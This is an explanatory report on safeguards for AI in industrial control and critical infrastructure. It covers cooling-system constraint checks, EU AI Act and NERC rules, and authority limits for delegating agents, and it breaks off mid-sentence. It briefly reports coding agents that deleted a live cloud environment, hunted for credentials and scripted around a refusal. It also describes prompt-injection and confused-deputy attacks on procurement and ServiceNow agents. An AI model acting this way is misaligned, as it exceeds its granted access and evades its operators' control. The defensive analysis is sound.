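In Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment*, Scott Reynolds, a past president of the International Society of Automation, argues that a plant following the existing ISA/IEC 62443 security standards should face little risk from embedded AI. Under those standards, equipment in one zone of the network can communicate only over connections that the company has explicitly allowed, so AI that tries to contact an unapproved outside service is blocked. These restrictions don't stop an AI system from sending a bad setpoint over an approved connection.

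### Google's cooling system

In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings to data centre staff, who decided whether to apply them. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports that the system cut cooling energy by around 40 percent. The staff told DeepMind that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and the next version applied the settings itself.

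*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how the new system worked. Every five minutes, cloud software collected readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect future energy use and temperature. The software chose the combination with the lowest predicted energy use among those that satisfied the safety constraints, and sent it to the data centre.

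Each proposed action had to pass two checks before it took effect. The cloud software first checked it against constraints that the data centre's operators had written, and the on-site control system then checked it against its own constraints. The on-site check therefore still applied if the cloud software or the connection to it introduced an error.

The software also estimated its confidence in each possible action and discarded those with low confidence. If the AI violated a constraint anyway, control switched automatically to a neutral state, gradually enough to avoid a sudden jolt to the equipment. Human commands overrode the AI, and operators could leave AI mode at any time, which returned control to the ordinary on-site rules.

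Energy savings rose from 12 percent when autonomous control started to around 30 percent nine months later. Savings were measured as the reduction in electricity used per unit of cooling, compared with the data centres' past performance. The engineers deliberately limited the system to a narrower range of settings than it might have used, accepting smaller savings. The 40 percent figure for the earlier system may not be directly comparable, so it doesn't establish how much this caution reduced the savings.

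Gamble and Gao's article is a company's account of its own product. It establishes that Google ran a cooling system this way and considered the result safe, but it doesn't report how often the system violated a constraint or how often staff took over. Comparing with past performance also can't fully separate the AI's contribution from changes in weather or equipment. The system was much easier to confine than the coding agents at PocketOS and Amazon because it could only output values for known controls. It couldn't search files for a credential or write a script to get around a refusal.

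### Limits that depend on a prediction

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a later project and explains in more detail how such limits work. The project tested a similar algorithm on a university's cooling plant and on a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Reinforcement learning software learns from the results of its actions which ones earn the most reward, which in this case meant using the least energy.

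The system had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on what the sensors would read afterwards. The software can easily guarantee that it meets the constraints on its actions. For example, if the chilled water must not be set below 5 degrees Celsius, the software never proposes 4. But it can only predict whether a room will still be below 24 degrees an hour from now, because that also depends on the weather and on how many people come in.

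Luo and colleagues trained a group of neural networks on the same data with different random starting points, and treated disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. For each candidate action $a$, let $\mu_c(a)$ be the average prediction for some sensor reading, $\sigma_c(a)$ the spread of the predictions, $u$ the upper limit for the reading and $\alpha$ a number that sets how cautious to be. The software kept the action only if

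$$\mu_c(a) + \alpha\,\sigma_c(a) \le u$$

Suppose the limit is 24 degrees and $\alpha$ is 2. An action with a predicted result of 23.2 degrees and a spread of 0.3 gives 23.8 and passes. An action with a lower prediction of 23.0 but a spread of 0.6 gives 24.2, so the software discards it. The software considered about 100,000 candidate actions this way every five minutes. It usually chose the passing action with the lowest cautious estimate of energy use. Occasionally it favoured an action whose energy use was uncertain, to learn from the result, so the company was in effect authorizing small experiments on a working building.

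The formula protects the building only if the predictions are right, and networks trained on the same data can all be wrong at once. In early versions, the networks learned to predict energy use while ignoring some of the settings, because the old controller had rarely varied them. This made their predictions useless for choosing an action, but a check on accuracy alone would have missed the fault because the predictions matched the historical data well. The researchers detected it by changing one setting slightly, for instance raising a chiller's target temperature by half a degree Fahrenheit, and comparing the predicted effect with what cooling engineers expected.

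The AI and the conventional controller ran the plant on alternate days for three months at each site, and the researchers compared hours with similar temperature and demand. The AI used about 9 percent less energy at one site and 13 percent less at the other. This is a stronger comparison than Google's, although it covers only two sites. The researchers published constraint results for one site, where the AI kept sensor readings within the limits most of the time, about as often as the conventional controller. Both controllers broke some limits that turned out to be too tight, and the researchers worked with Trane, which supplied the building controls, to correct them.

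Correcting a limit may be reasonable, but it also widens what the AI may do. A company should treat the change as a new authorization, approved by someone responsible for the equipment and not for the energy savings.

### Industrial AI in 2025 and 2026

Google's system is now eight years old, and there is little evidence on its successors. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still bases its case for commercial cooling on the same two building trials. The survey doesn't count Google's system as confirmed reinforcement learning, although Luo and colleagues describe the system's core algorithm as similar to their own.

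In October 2025 the Japanese automation company Yokogawa announced that several coordinated AI agents were directly controlling a more hazardous process, acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. These agents use reinforcement learning and are not language models. According to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone*, Yokogawa trained the agents and evaluated their reliability in a simulator of the plant, and introduced them in three phases. It then connected them to the plant's existing control system so that that system's safety functions still applied.

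Cook (2025) reports that the plant has used 10 to 15 percent less steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the gas, and about 5 percent less power. These are company figures, with no published comparison like the one in the two buildings. According to Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents*, Yokogawa defines this kind of AI as able to handle, to some extent, situations it hasn't encountered before. That ability is useful, but nobody can test the agents' response to every new situation in advance, which is a reason to keep the older safety functions.

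Grid operators have been more cautious. *Market Insight*, from the analyst firm Verdantix, finds that utilities are adopting AI for forecasting and planning but seldom for autonomous real-time control. In June, Amazon Web Services (2026) presented an AI "co-operator" for grid control rooms that runs simulations and lays out risks and options, but likewise leaves the decision to a person.

Many companies don't know whether their AI systems can send commands to industrial equipment. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) reports on a SANS Institute survey in which 37 percent of organizations had deployed or were piloting AI for automation, optimization or process control. Of the AI systems in operation, 26 percent could write data or commands back to control systems, mostly through the cloud, and respondents weren't sure about another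 26 percent. One reason is that the companies supplying the AI platform, the cloud hosting and the equipment each know only their own part, and none of them documents whether the combination can send commands.

Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) reports similar findings from a survey with commercial sponsors. Only 11.9 percent of respondents had formally mapped which AI decisions could directly affect physical processes, safety systems or continued operation. A company that hasn't done this can't apply the agencies' advice to limit active control, because it doesn't know where AI has active control.

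### One setpoint change, by two routes

Suppose a data centre chills its water to 7 degrees Celsius, and an AI system calculates that 9 degrees would save electricity without overheating the servers. The company allows any temperature from 6 to 10 degrees.

If the AI only advises, the plant sends its readings out through the buffer zone, and the model returns a recommendation. An engineer compares the recommendation with the equipment's specifications and the day's expected demand. If the engineer approves, an operator enters 9 degrees at the control screen, and the controller confirms the value is within its range.

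When AI controls equipment directly, as at Google, no one reviews each change. The cloud software checks that a proposed setting, such as 9 degrees, meets the operators' constraints and that its confidence in the setting is high enough. The on-site system then checks the setting again before applying it.

| What someone or something verifies | AI advises, a person decides | AI controls directly | If the check fails |
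|---|---|---|---|
| The value is within the allowed range | Engineer, then controller | Cloud software, then on-site system | The change doesn't go ahead as proposed |
| The predicted result is safe | Engineer | Model's prediction and confidence estimate | The engineer declines, or the software picks another action |
| The plant stays within its limits afterwards | Operator and alarms | Automatic monitoring | The operator restores 7 degrees, or control returns to the on-site rules |
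| The process hasn't reached a dangerous threshold | Safety system, where there is one | Safety system, where there is one | The safety system brings the equipment to a safe state |

Gamble and Gao don't specify whether the on-site system kept the old setting or substituted another when it rejected an action. In the later trials, the building's control system could modify an action before passing it to the equipment. If it does, the AI needs a record of the setting that actually ran, or it will learn to associate the result with the wrong setting.

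Michael Hoffman, who wrote the SANS survey report, recommends further checks between the AI and the controller. One of them caps how fast a setpoint can change, because a sudden jump can trigger an emergency shutdown even when the final value is acceptable. If $s_t$ is the setpoint in cycle $t$ and $r$ the largest change allowed per cycle, the device between them enforces

$$s_{\min} \le s_t \le s_{\max} \quad\text{and}\quad |s_t - s_{t-1}| \le r$$

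With a cap of half a degree per five-minute cycle, the change from 7 to 9 degrees takes four cycles. If the servers start to warm up at 8 degrees, the monitoring or an operator has time to stop the change. Hoffman would also flag values outside the normal operating range and require a person to approve safety-related changes.

A faulty sensor can make both routes fail. Luo and colleagues found that temperature sensors drifted over time. If the main thermometer reads two degrees too low, water at 11 degrees appears to be at 9, and the engineer, the model and the on-site system all use the wrong reading. The nine agencies recommend training staff to check the AI's output against other sensors and their own senses. A safety system with its own thermometer isn't affected by the error in the main one.

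These bounds also hold only if the AI can't rewrite them. NIST advises plants to leave the key on controllers and safety systems in the "Run" position except while someone is programming them. On many controllers this is a physical key, and "Run" blocks changes to the program, so an agent with every password on the network still can't change the limits stored there. This precaution would matter more for a language model that can write controller code than for a system like Google's, which could only choose settings.

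### When a person is too slow to approve

A system that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. In the trials by Luo and colleagues, each decision set up to 12 values. An engineer who spent two minutes reviewing each decision would need 9.6 hours a day. The results from Claude Code suggest the engineer would soon stop reading the decisions carefully. Google's operators complained about the effort even when the AI only made recommendations.

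As with software changes, an approval can go out of date. If an engineer approves a water temperature of 9 degrees at noon and an operator applies it at 12:30, the servers may be under a heavier load by then and need colder water.

The agencies acknowledge part of this problem when they advise caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems "can escalate before operators become aware of them". That is a good reason for limiting such AI, and also for not relying on an operator as the main safeguard. NIST considers human oversight essential in most safety-critical operations but notes that people may be unable to reliably meet the timing requirements of some processes.

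A grid failure can leave operators little time to approve an AI agent's actions. On 28 April 2025, the Spanish and Portuguese power grids collapsed in less than 90 seconds and more than 50 million people lost power, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. Digital Substation reports that restoring power took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. No AI caused the collapse, but an operator asked to approve an action during those 90 seconds would barely have had time to understand the request.

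Independent equipment can enforce limits whether or not anyone is watching. A safety system set to cut off the fuel at 14 bar does so whether the pressure rose because of a broken valve, a careless operator or an AI model. Engineers can spend weeks choosing the threshold before the plant starts, and the equipment applies it in a fraction of a second. People then approve the AI's range, any widening of that range and a restart after a shutdown, much as they can in automated trading. The occasional change outside the normal range can still wait for an operator if the process can safely stay at its current setting until then.

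A threshold covers only a danger that someone foresaw. Luo and colleagues found that a building manager could easily recognize a problem in a particular situation but had great difficulty listing every constraint in advance. Some of the constraints they did write conflicted, leaving the AI with no permitted action. A system in that position needs a fallback, because doing nothing while the temperature rises also has consequences.

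Existing protections didn't contain the combination of circumstances behind the Iberian blackout. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator and therefore an interested party, concluded that these circumstances far exceeded the "N-1" criterion, under which a grid must withstand the loss of any single component. The expert panel convened by ENTSO-E (2026), the European association of grid operators, found many interacting causes, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and the rapid disconnection of generators. PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* notes that some rooftop solar units disconnected when their own protection reacted to the voltage. Disconnecting protects the unit but removes power from an already unstable grid.

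Shutting down is therefore a better safeguard for some processes than for others. Cutting off a boiler's fuel makes it safer, but a hospital isn't safer without electricity, and servers soon overheat without cooling. Processes that have to keep running need another way to operate when a limit takes effect, such as Google's on-site rules.

### Keeping the fallback usable

NIST describes stepping down from full automation to an emergency mode with more operator involvement, then to fully manual operation. Each step depends on equipment and people that the plant may rarely use. The nine agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills to run the plant without it. Cook says the AI at Fadhili has reduced manual intervention, which is a benefit but also gives operators less practice. In *Preparing Critical Infrastructure for the AI Revolution*, Dragos, an industrial security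 company, asks operators whether they could still run manually or on older systems if an AI service suddenly disappeared. That could happen if the supplier went out of business.

In the trials in the two buildings, the AI and the conventional controller alternated daily. As a side effect, the staff knew that the old controller and the handover still worked. The researchers excluded the first two hours after each handover, in case the previous controller's settings were still affecting the results. After a trial ends, a company could continue this rotation less often and include some shifts under manual control. It would lose a little of the energy saving on those days, but it would discover a broken fallback while the AI was still available.

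## What EU law requires of AI in critical infrastructure

The nine agencies' advice on industrial AI is voluntary, but some similar precautions will become legal duties in the European Union in December 2027 under *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), known as the AI Act. The Act's main duties apply to AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Companies may still use these systems if they meet the requirements. The Act classifies a whole system based on the purpose its provider intended, whereas the agencies' May 2026 advice on agents rates single actions.

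### How a system becomes high-risk

Point 2 of the Act's *Annex III* covers AI systems that their providers mean to serve as "safety components" in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or water, gas, heating and electricity supplies.

Recital 55, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, describes safety components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, or people and property, but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function. Its examples are fire alarm controls in cloud computing centres and water pressure monitoring. Components intended solely for cybersecurity don't count.

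In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus, amended the definition. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems used solely for non-safety aspects of functions such as automation or performance optimization don't qualify unless their failure would endanger health and safety. A pump controller described as an efficiency tool could therefore still qualify.

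The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) predate this amendment by two months and interpret the category narrowly. Under the draft, a system qualifies only if it directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure and its user is a "critical entity" that a member state has identified under a separate directive. So the same pressure controller could be high-risk at a city's water company but not at a small town's. The draft includes natural gas treatment but leaves out oil refining. Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, reports that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

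A provider can claim an exemption for a system that performs only a minor task, such as sorting documents into categories. It can't get one just by adding a human reviewer, and it can't avoid the rules by splitting the work among several agents. If one agent reads the sensors, another calculates a setting and a third sends the command, the European Commission would assess them as one system.

### Three agents at a water company

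Suppose a government has identified a water company as critical, and the company uses three agents. One schedules maintenance, one adjusts water pressure, and one watches the network for cyber attacks.

The maintenance agent is a borderline case. The draft counts detecting the need for maintenance as a safety function if skipping the work could directly lead to injury or damage, but it excludes predictive maintenance for roads and gas pipelines. The gas tool is excluded because it doesn't control safety functions and the existing safety systems keep working independently. By that reasoning, the agent is probably not high-risk if engineers still inspect the equipment on a fixed timetable. It is much more likely to be high-risk if the company drops the timetable and relies on the agent to notice a worn relief valve. An agent that only assigns crews to repairs the engineers have already ordered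 does organizational work, which the draft also excludes.

The pressure agent is probably high-risk, though the recital mentions only monitoring pressure, not adjusting it. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples, includes AI that adjusts traffic lights in response to traffic, which is a close parallel. Too much pressure can burst a main, and too little can let contaminated groundwater into the pipes. The company might argue that the agent only saves electricity and that separate relief valves provide the protection. The draft takes backup systems into account, but under the July amendment the company would also have to show that the agent's failure wouldn't endanger anyone.

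The cyber agent is the clearest exclusion if it only monitors. The Commission's examples exclude a similar tool for energy networks that looks for suspicious traffic and alerts security staff. Exclusion is less certain if the agent can also disconnect a controller it flags as taken over by an attacker. Its purpose would still be cybersecurity, but a false alarm could stop a pump. The recital supports excluding such an agent, while the amended rule on dangerous failures supports covering it. The draft doesn't address this conflict.

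Some of the European Commission's electricity examples are also hard to reconcile. In one, a system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load distribution or shutdowns is high-risk. In another, a system that detects such anomalies for a human operator to check is not high-risk, because it only enriches the operator's decision. The same product could fit both descriptions. The second example also fits poorly with the draft's principle that human involvement doesn't change a system's classification.

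The Commission excludes a tool that warns of power cuts partly because a false warning wouldn't cause a power cut. It doesn't consider a missed warning, which could matter more if operators depend on the tool.

### What the provider and the operator must do

Article 9 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage the system's risks throughout its life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, reduce them, and test the system before sale. For the pressure agent, the provider would have to consider a faulty sensor and an operator who enters the wrong limit.

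Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically, and both the provider and the company using it must keep any logs they control for at least six months. The Act specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognize faces at a distance. The provider of an infrastructure agent must therefore decide whether to record every tool call and the credential used for it.

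The company using the system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The company must also monitor the system and suspend its use if the system presents a serious risk. If the system seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, the provider must report the incident to the authorities within two days of learning of it.

Providers of infrastructure systems assess their own compliance before sale, without an outside examiner. This makes the classification rules more important, because a provider who wrongly decides that its product isn't a safety component may never do the assessment.

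### Oversight of the system, not approval of each action

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the current text of the Act's rule on human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limitations, monitor it, interpret its output, and disregard, override or reverse that output. They must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it "in a safe state".

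The pressure agent's provider has to determine what a safe state is. If stopping the agent leaves a valve half open, the stop button could cause an accident. A better design would return control to the conventional controller at a fixed pressure, much as Google's cooling system fell back to its on-site rules.

Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each action. The agent could adjust the pressure every five minutes without asking, as long as a trained operator can follow what it is doing and take over. The Act doesn't list actions that need approval, but oversight must be in proportion to the system's risk, autonomy and context, so a provider might reasonably require approval before the agent cuts off a whole district.

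Reversing an output helps only if someone notices the problem before it does physical damage. Article 14 requires the system's design to help overseers remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output. The survey of coding-agent users by Wu, Wermke and colleagues suggested that awareness may not be enough.

The Act explicitly requires a two-person check only for remote biometric identification. A company or authority may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities where it would be disproportionate. According to Recital 73, as excerpted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the rule exists because an incorrect match can have serious consequences. A wrong command to a water system can too, but there may not be time for a second person to check the command when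 pressure is rising in a pipe, as there usually is with a biometric match.

### When the rules apply

None of these high-risk duties applied in December 2026. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them by 16 months for infrastructure and the other uses in Annex III. The dates are now:

- 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, including infrastructure
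- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts

The European Union justified the delay by pointing out that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Without the delay, companies would have had to comply before they had the standards that explain how to do so.

The duties will apply to systems already on the market before these dates only if their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If a provider lawfully sells one unit of a pressure agent in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements. But agents usually change before long, as providers replace the underlying model and add tools. The omnibus doesn't specify whether a new model counts as a significant change. If a new model doesn't count, a very different agent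 could keep the old one's exemption.

### The American rule on grid operators

The United States has no equivalent of the EU's infrastructure category, but it has a binding rule on who runs the grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards that become mandatory when the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them. Under one of these, PER-003-2, organizations that balance supply and demand, operate transmission lines or coordinate reliability across a region must staff their real-time operating positions with system operators who hold a valid NERC certificate. Operators earn the certificate by passing an exam and maintain it with further training.

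NERC defines a system operator as an individual at a control centre who operates the main power grid, or directs its operation, in real time. An AI agent can't hold the certificate this job requires, so a company can't use one as a system operator. Uncertified staff may perform an operator's reliability tasks only under the direct supervision of a certified operator at that position, who remains responsible for the result.

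PER-003-2 doesn't require the certified operator to approve each command. Grid software already adjusts the output of power plants every few seconds without human approval, so a company might be able to connect an AI agent to the controls in a similar way and keep a certified operator at the desk. The standard would ensure that a qualified person was present, but not that they could understand the agent or stop it in time. Article 14 addresses the system's design more directly, but the EU requires overseers to be competent without requiring a standard exam.

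No binding federal rule appears to deal specifically with AI agents in these control rooms. NERC's mandatory cyber security standards cover equipment whose failure or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes, whether or not it uses AI, so they can apply to the computers an agent runs on. The standards restrict access to that equipment but don't determine which switching decisions an agent may make.

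### Whether the category is too narrow

One objection to the EU's approach is that an intended purpose is a poor guide to what a general-purpose agent will do. Suppose the water company has an agent prepare monthly reports. The agent finds a password for the pressure controls in an old file and changes a setting to correct what it takes for an error. The provider never intended the agent as a safety component, so the high-risk duties wouldn't have applied. Something similar happened at PocketOS.

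If the company deliberately uses a general-purpose agent as a safety component, it takes on the provider's duties under Article 25. The original provider must normally supply documentation and technical access, but it is exempt from this duty if it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. The company would then be responsible for the risks of a model it didn't build and can't fully inspect.

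The focus on physical safety also leaves out serious disruption. Cloud computing is part of critical digital infrastructure, yet a coding agent that can delete a cloud provider's live environment, as Kiro did at Amazon, has no safety function under the Commission's draft. Recital 55 gives disruption to social and economic life as a reason for the category, and a cloud outage could cause a great deal of such disruption without damaging any equipment.

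The argument against a wider category is that most AI in infrastructure companies can do little physical harm. If every tool at a water company were high-risk, the provider of a billing chatbot would need the same risk management, documentation and oversight as the provider of the pressure agent. Small suppliers might withdraw useful products, which could even reduce safety if, for example, a company gave up a program that predicts which pipes will leak. The European Union changed the definition in July partly because the old one could have led to more systems being classified as high-risk than the danger justified. Other laws also address some of the risks outside the category. The NIS2 Directive, the EU's main cyber security law, requires many infrastructure companies to control access to their systems, whatever software they use.

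Basing the category on what an agent can change could address both concerns. An agent with write access to pumps, valves or live cloud environments would qualify whatever its stated purpose, but a billing chatbot without that access would not. Companies could then avoid the extra duties by removing access an agent doesn't need, as is already recommended under the principle of least privilege. But they would have to know what each agent can access, and the SANS Institute survey suggests that many don't.

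## Agents that pass authority to other agents

A company that knows what each of its agents can access may still not know what they can do through one another. The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies illustrate this with a hypothetical procurement agent in their May 2026 guidance. An organization lets the agent approve purchases and deal with suppliers, and gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts to save time. It reviews these permissions only when it installs the agent. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output without checking it. An attacker then takes over a low-risk tool that the agent uses, and uses carefully worded requests to get the agent to change contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out each action.

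The attacker needed no credential for the payment system, because the procurement agent acted as a confused deputy for the minor tool. Every other agent that trusted the procurement agent could spread the damage.

In November 2025 the security company AppOmni reported a similar weakness in ServiceNow's Now Assist, a commercial product that businesses use to automate work such as handling support tickets. By default, its agents could find and call on one another. Someone with little access could leave instructions in a record. If an agent read that record while doing a harmless task for another user, the instructions could make it call on a more powerful agent, which acted with that user's rights. ServiceNow replied that the product was working as intended, and updated its documentation.

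### Why handing over a task needs authorization

When one agent hands a task to another, the handover determines who can act later and with what authority, though it can look harmless because nothing has happened yet. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an agent that prepares a report and asks a second agent to review it. The first agent is allowed to read the source records, but it needs separate permission to send the draft to the reviewer, because doing so discloses the records' contents to another party. Similarly, permission to pay a supplier doesn't include permission to appoint another payer.

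Before a delegation takes effect, a system has to check whether the delegating agent has the authority and whether it may pass that authority on. In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) suggest a depth limit $K$ for the second check. With $K = 0$ the recipient can't delegate further, and with $K = 1$ it can do so once. They also describe delegations that are valid only under certain conditions, such as inside the company network, and delegations that several people must approve.

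The six agencies' rule prohibits unapproved delegation without an expiry time and a record. It is less clear about approval, because it could be read as allowing an unapproved delegation that has both. An expiry time limits how long a mistake lasts, and a record helps investigators afterwards, but neither prevents an agent from giving payment rights to the wrong agent. Delegation for a privileged operation therefore needs prior approval.

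### Acting as someone and acting for someone

The simplest way to give an agent authority is to let it use a person's login. This is called impersonation, and it is still common. *AI Identity*, an April 2026 review by Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, cites a survey in which only 21.9 percent of organizations treated agents as having their own identities. Others ran agents on inherited human credentials or shared keys, with 45.6 percent using shared keys. The six agencies recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic identity, keeping a registry of approved agents and their roles, and denying access to any agent not in the registry.

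An agent with its own identity can act on behalf of someone without pretending to be that person. OAuth, the standard behind most screens that ask whether an app may access an account, supports this through token exchange. Suppose a manager asks a procurement agent to organize a conference. The agent sends its own credential and the manager's token to the server that issues tokens. The server returns a new token with separate fields for the manager and the agent, so a service that receives it can check both. If the procurement agent passes part of the job to a sub-agent, another exchange can produce a token that adds the sub-agent and still lists the procurement agent.

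However, recording a delegation chain doesn't limit what each agent in it can do. Muruaga (2026) points out in *Bounded Agents* that token exchange doesn't by itself reduce the permissions at each step. A sub-agent that only has to book hotels could receive a token that accurately lists every party in the chain but still carries all of the procurement agent's permissions.

### Tokens that can only be narrowed

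Some newer tokens let the holder add restrictions but not remove them. Suppose the procurement agent's token allows it to search, book and pay. Before passing the token on, the agent adds signed conditions that limit it to hotel bookings and make it expire at five o'clock. The sub-agent can add further conditions, such as a limit to a single hotel, but deleting an earlier one would invalidate the signatures. The receiving service enforces every condition in the token.

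The holder of a token can add a restriction without contacting its issuer, which is useful when agents work for different companies. But the issuer may then not know who holds a copy, which makes the authority harder to withdraw. A short expiry time helps, although a long task will need new tokens as the old ones expire. Expiry also doesn't stop a payment the agent has already sent.

Narrowing enforces the basic rule of delegation, that each agent's authority must be a subset of its delegator's. If $S_0$ is the person's authority and $S_i$ the authority of the $i$-th agent in the chain, then

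$$S_i \subseteq S_{i-1}$$

An agent's effective authority is the overlap of everything that limits it. If $U$ is what the user may do, $A$ what the agent may do, $T$ what the user granted for this task and $P$ what the organization's policy allows, the agent may do only

$$E = U \cap A \cap T \cap P$$

In the conference example, the manager may approve purchases up to 10,000 dollars. The company set up the procurement agent to buy travel, equipment and catering, but not to hire contractors. The manager authorizes it to spend up to 5,000 dollars until Friday, and company policy permits only approved suppliers. The agent may therefore spend up to 5,000 dollars on travel, equipment and catering from approved suppliers until Friday. It can't hire a speaker as a contractor, even though the manager could.

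In Muruaga's design, software that the agents don't control calculates this overlap at each step. The permitted resources, actions and types of data can only shrink along the chain, and the list of forbidden combinations can only grow. For example, a company might allow an agent to read confidential files and to send email outside the company, but not to do both in one session. If a sub-agent's own role forbids another combination, the sub-agent has to respect both prohibitions.

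Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, so that the test of the design wouldn't depend on whether a model resists an attack. In one set of tests, the share of attacks that sent data out fell from between 75 and 100 percent, depending on the domain, to zero. With a further check that each action fitted the declared task, the share of destructive actions that succeeded fell from 38.6 to 4.0 percent. The agents' performance on legitimate tasks also fell, by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another. Most of these tests concern forbidden actions and combinations, but Muruaga also ran 99 scenarios with delegation chains of two to eight steps. The design doesn't examine the details of every call, so a payment to the wrong account could still pass if payments are within the agent's scope.

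### Looking up authority when the agent acts

A token records the permissions that existed when the server issued it. If a manager moves to another department on Wednesday, a token issued on Monday may still carry the old rights. Ibrahim and Li of Huawei avoid this by checking every request against a live graph of people, agents, resources and delegations. An agent may open a document only if it has an active session in the right part of the organization and a person with access to the document has delegated to it, directly or through other agents.

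In one example, a developer gives a planning agent access to a project. The planner lets one sub-agent read documents and another change code. A design document contains a planted instruction to push the project's code to production. The reading agent may try to follow the instruction, but the system will refuse because that agent has no permission to change code.

The coding agent, however, does have that permission. If the reading agent repeats the instruction in its summary and the planner passes it on, the coding agent can carry it out with a valid delegation from Alice. Narrow permissions prevent an agent from exceeding its authority, but they can't ensure that a request from another agent reflects what the person wanted.

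Ibrahim and Li proved that every agent their system authorizes has a delegation chain from a person with the necessary permission and an active session in the right scope. But the rule as written doesn't require the delegation and the session to come from the same person. If Bob has delegated to an agent that also has a session open for Carol's task, his delegation and her session could together satisfy the conditions for opening Bob's document. Santos-Grueiro's tests of approvals raised the same problem, and the remedy was to require a single approval to meet every condition. A company could do something similar by giving the agent a separate identity for each person's task.

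The speed tests ran on a single computer, not in a working company, and used artificial data modelled on shared drives and workplace chat. The drive tests had up to 1,000 users and about 786,000 recorded relationships. The median check took less than 7 milliseconds, even though the graph kept changing as agents started new sessions. In the largest cases, the average check took about twice as long as it did without the agent rules, and some requests were much slower than the median.

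### Three valid tokens and one budget

The subset rule doesn't limit the total that sub-agents can spend. Suppose the procurement agent has 5,000 dollars for the conference and delegates to three sub-agents, for travel, equipment and catering. It gives each a token with a limit of 5,000 dollars. No sub-agent has a higher limit than the procurement agent, so all three tokens follow the rule. Each sub-agent then makes a 5,000-dollar payment. The payment service approves all three because each token is genuine, unexpired and has a high enough limit, so the company spends 15,000 dollars.

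If $B$ is the budget, $b_i$ the limit in sub-agent $i$'s token and $s_i$ the amount that sub-agent spends, the service has checked that $s_i \le b_i \le B$ for each one. The manager intended a limit on the total:

$$s_1 + s_2 + s_3 \le B$$

No single token contains the information needed to check total spending across several tokens. *AIP* (2026) proposes an identity protocol for agents in which each token has its own spending ceiling, and it states that the software running the agents has to track the total.

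One solution is to split the parent agent's budget. *Concordat* (2026) describes software that subtracts a sub-agent's allowance from its parent's budget when the parent delegates a task, so nobody can spend the same allowance twice. An early version accepted negative amounts, so giving a sub-agent minus 1,000 dollars would have raised the parent's budget by 1,000 dollars. *Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 cases of agents overrunning their budgets, uses the Rust programming language to prevent double spending. A program that reuses a budget after spending or delegating it won't compile. This check works within one program but can't control copies of a budget on other computers.

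The other solution is a shared counter that the payment service checks before every payment. As with the AP2 budget, the service has to check the balance and reserve the money in one step. The table compares how the designs handle three requests in a row from the sub-agents. In the split design, travel and equipment get 2,000 dollars each, and catering gets 1,000.

| Request | Three tokens for $5,000 | Split budget | Shared counter |
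|---|---|---|---|
| Travel, $2,400 | Accepted | Refused | Accepted, $2,600 left |
| Equipment, $1,900 | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted, $700 left |
| Catering, $900 | Accepted | Accepted | Refused |
| Total spent | $5,200 | $2,800 | $4,300 |

Splitting the budget among sub-agents keeps total spending within it, but one sub-agent may be unable to make a reasonable purchase while another has money left. A shared counter uses the money more flexibly, but the sub-agents must be able to reach it. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, prove that no design can avoid this trade-off entirely. If a network failure cuts two sub-agents off from each other when there is only enough money left for one purchase, neither can tell whether the other has spent it. They can overspend if both are allowed to proceed, so at least one has to wait unless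 the money was allocated beforehand. A company could combine the methods by giving each sub-agent a small allowance to spend offline and tracking the rest with the shared counter.

### When a payment may or may not have happened

A counter can also go wrong when a reply gets lost. Suppose the travel sub-agent reserves 2,000 dollars and sends a payment but gets no reply. The software treats the payment as failed and returns the money to the budget. The other sub-agents spend the full 5,000 dollars, and then the delayed travel payment goes through. The company has spent 7,000 dollars, although the counter never recorded more than 5,000.

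Zhu and Wang therefore keep the money unavailable until the payment service confirms what happened. Their accounts must always satisfy

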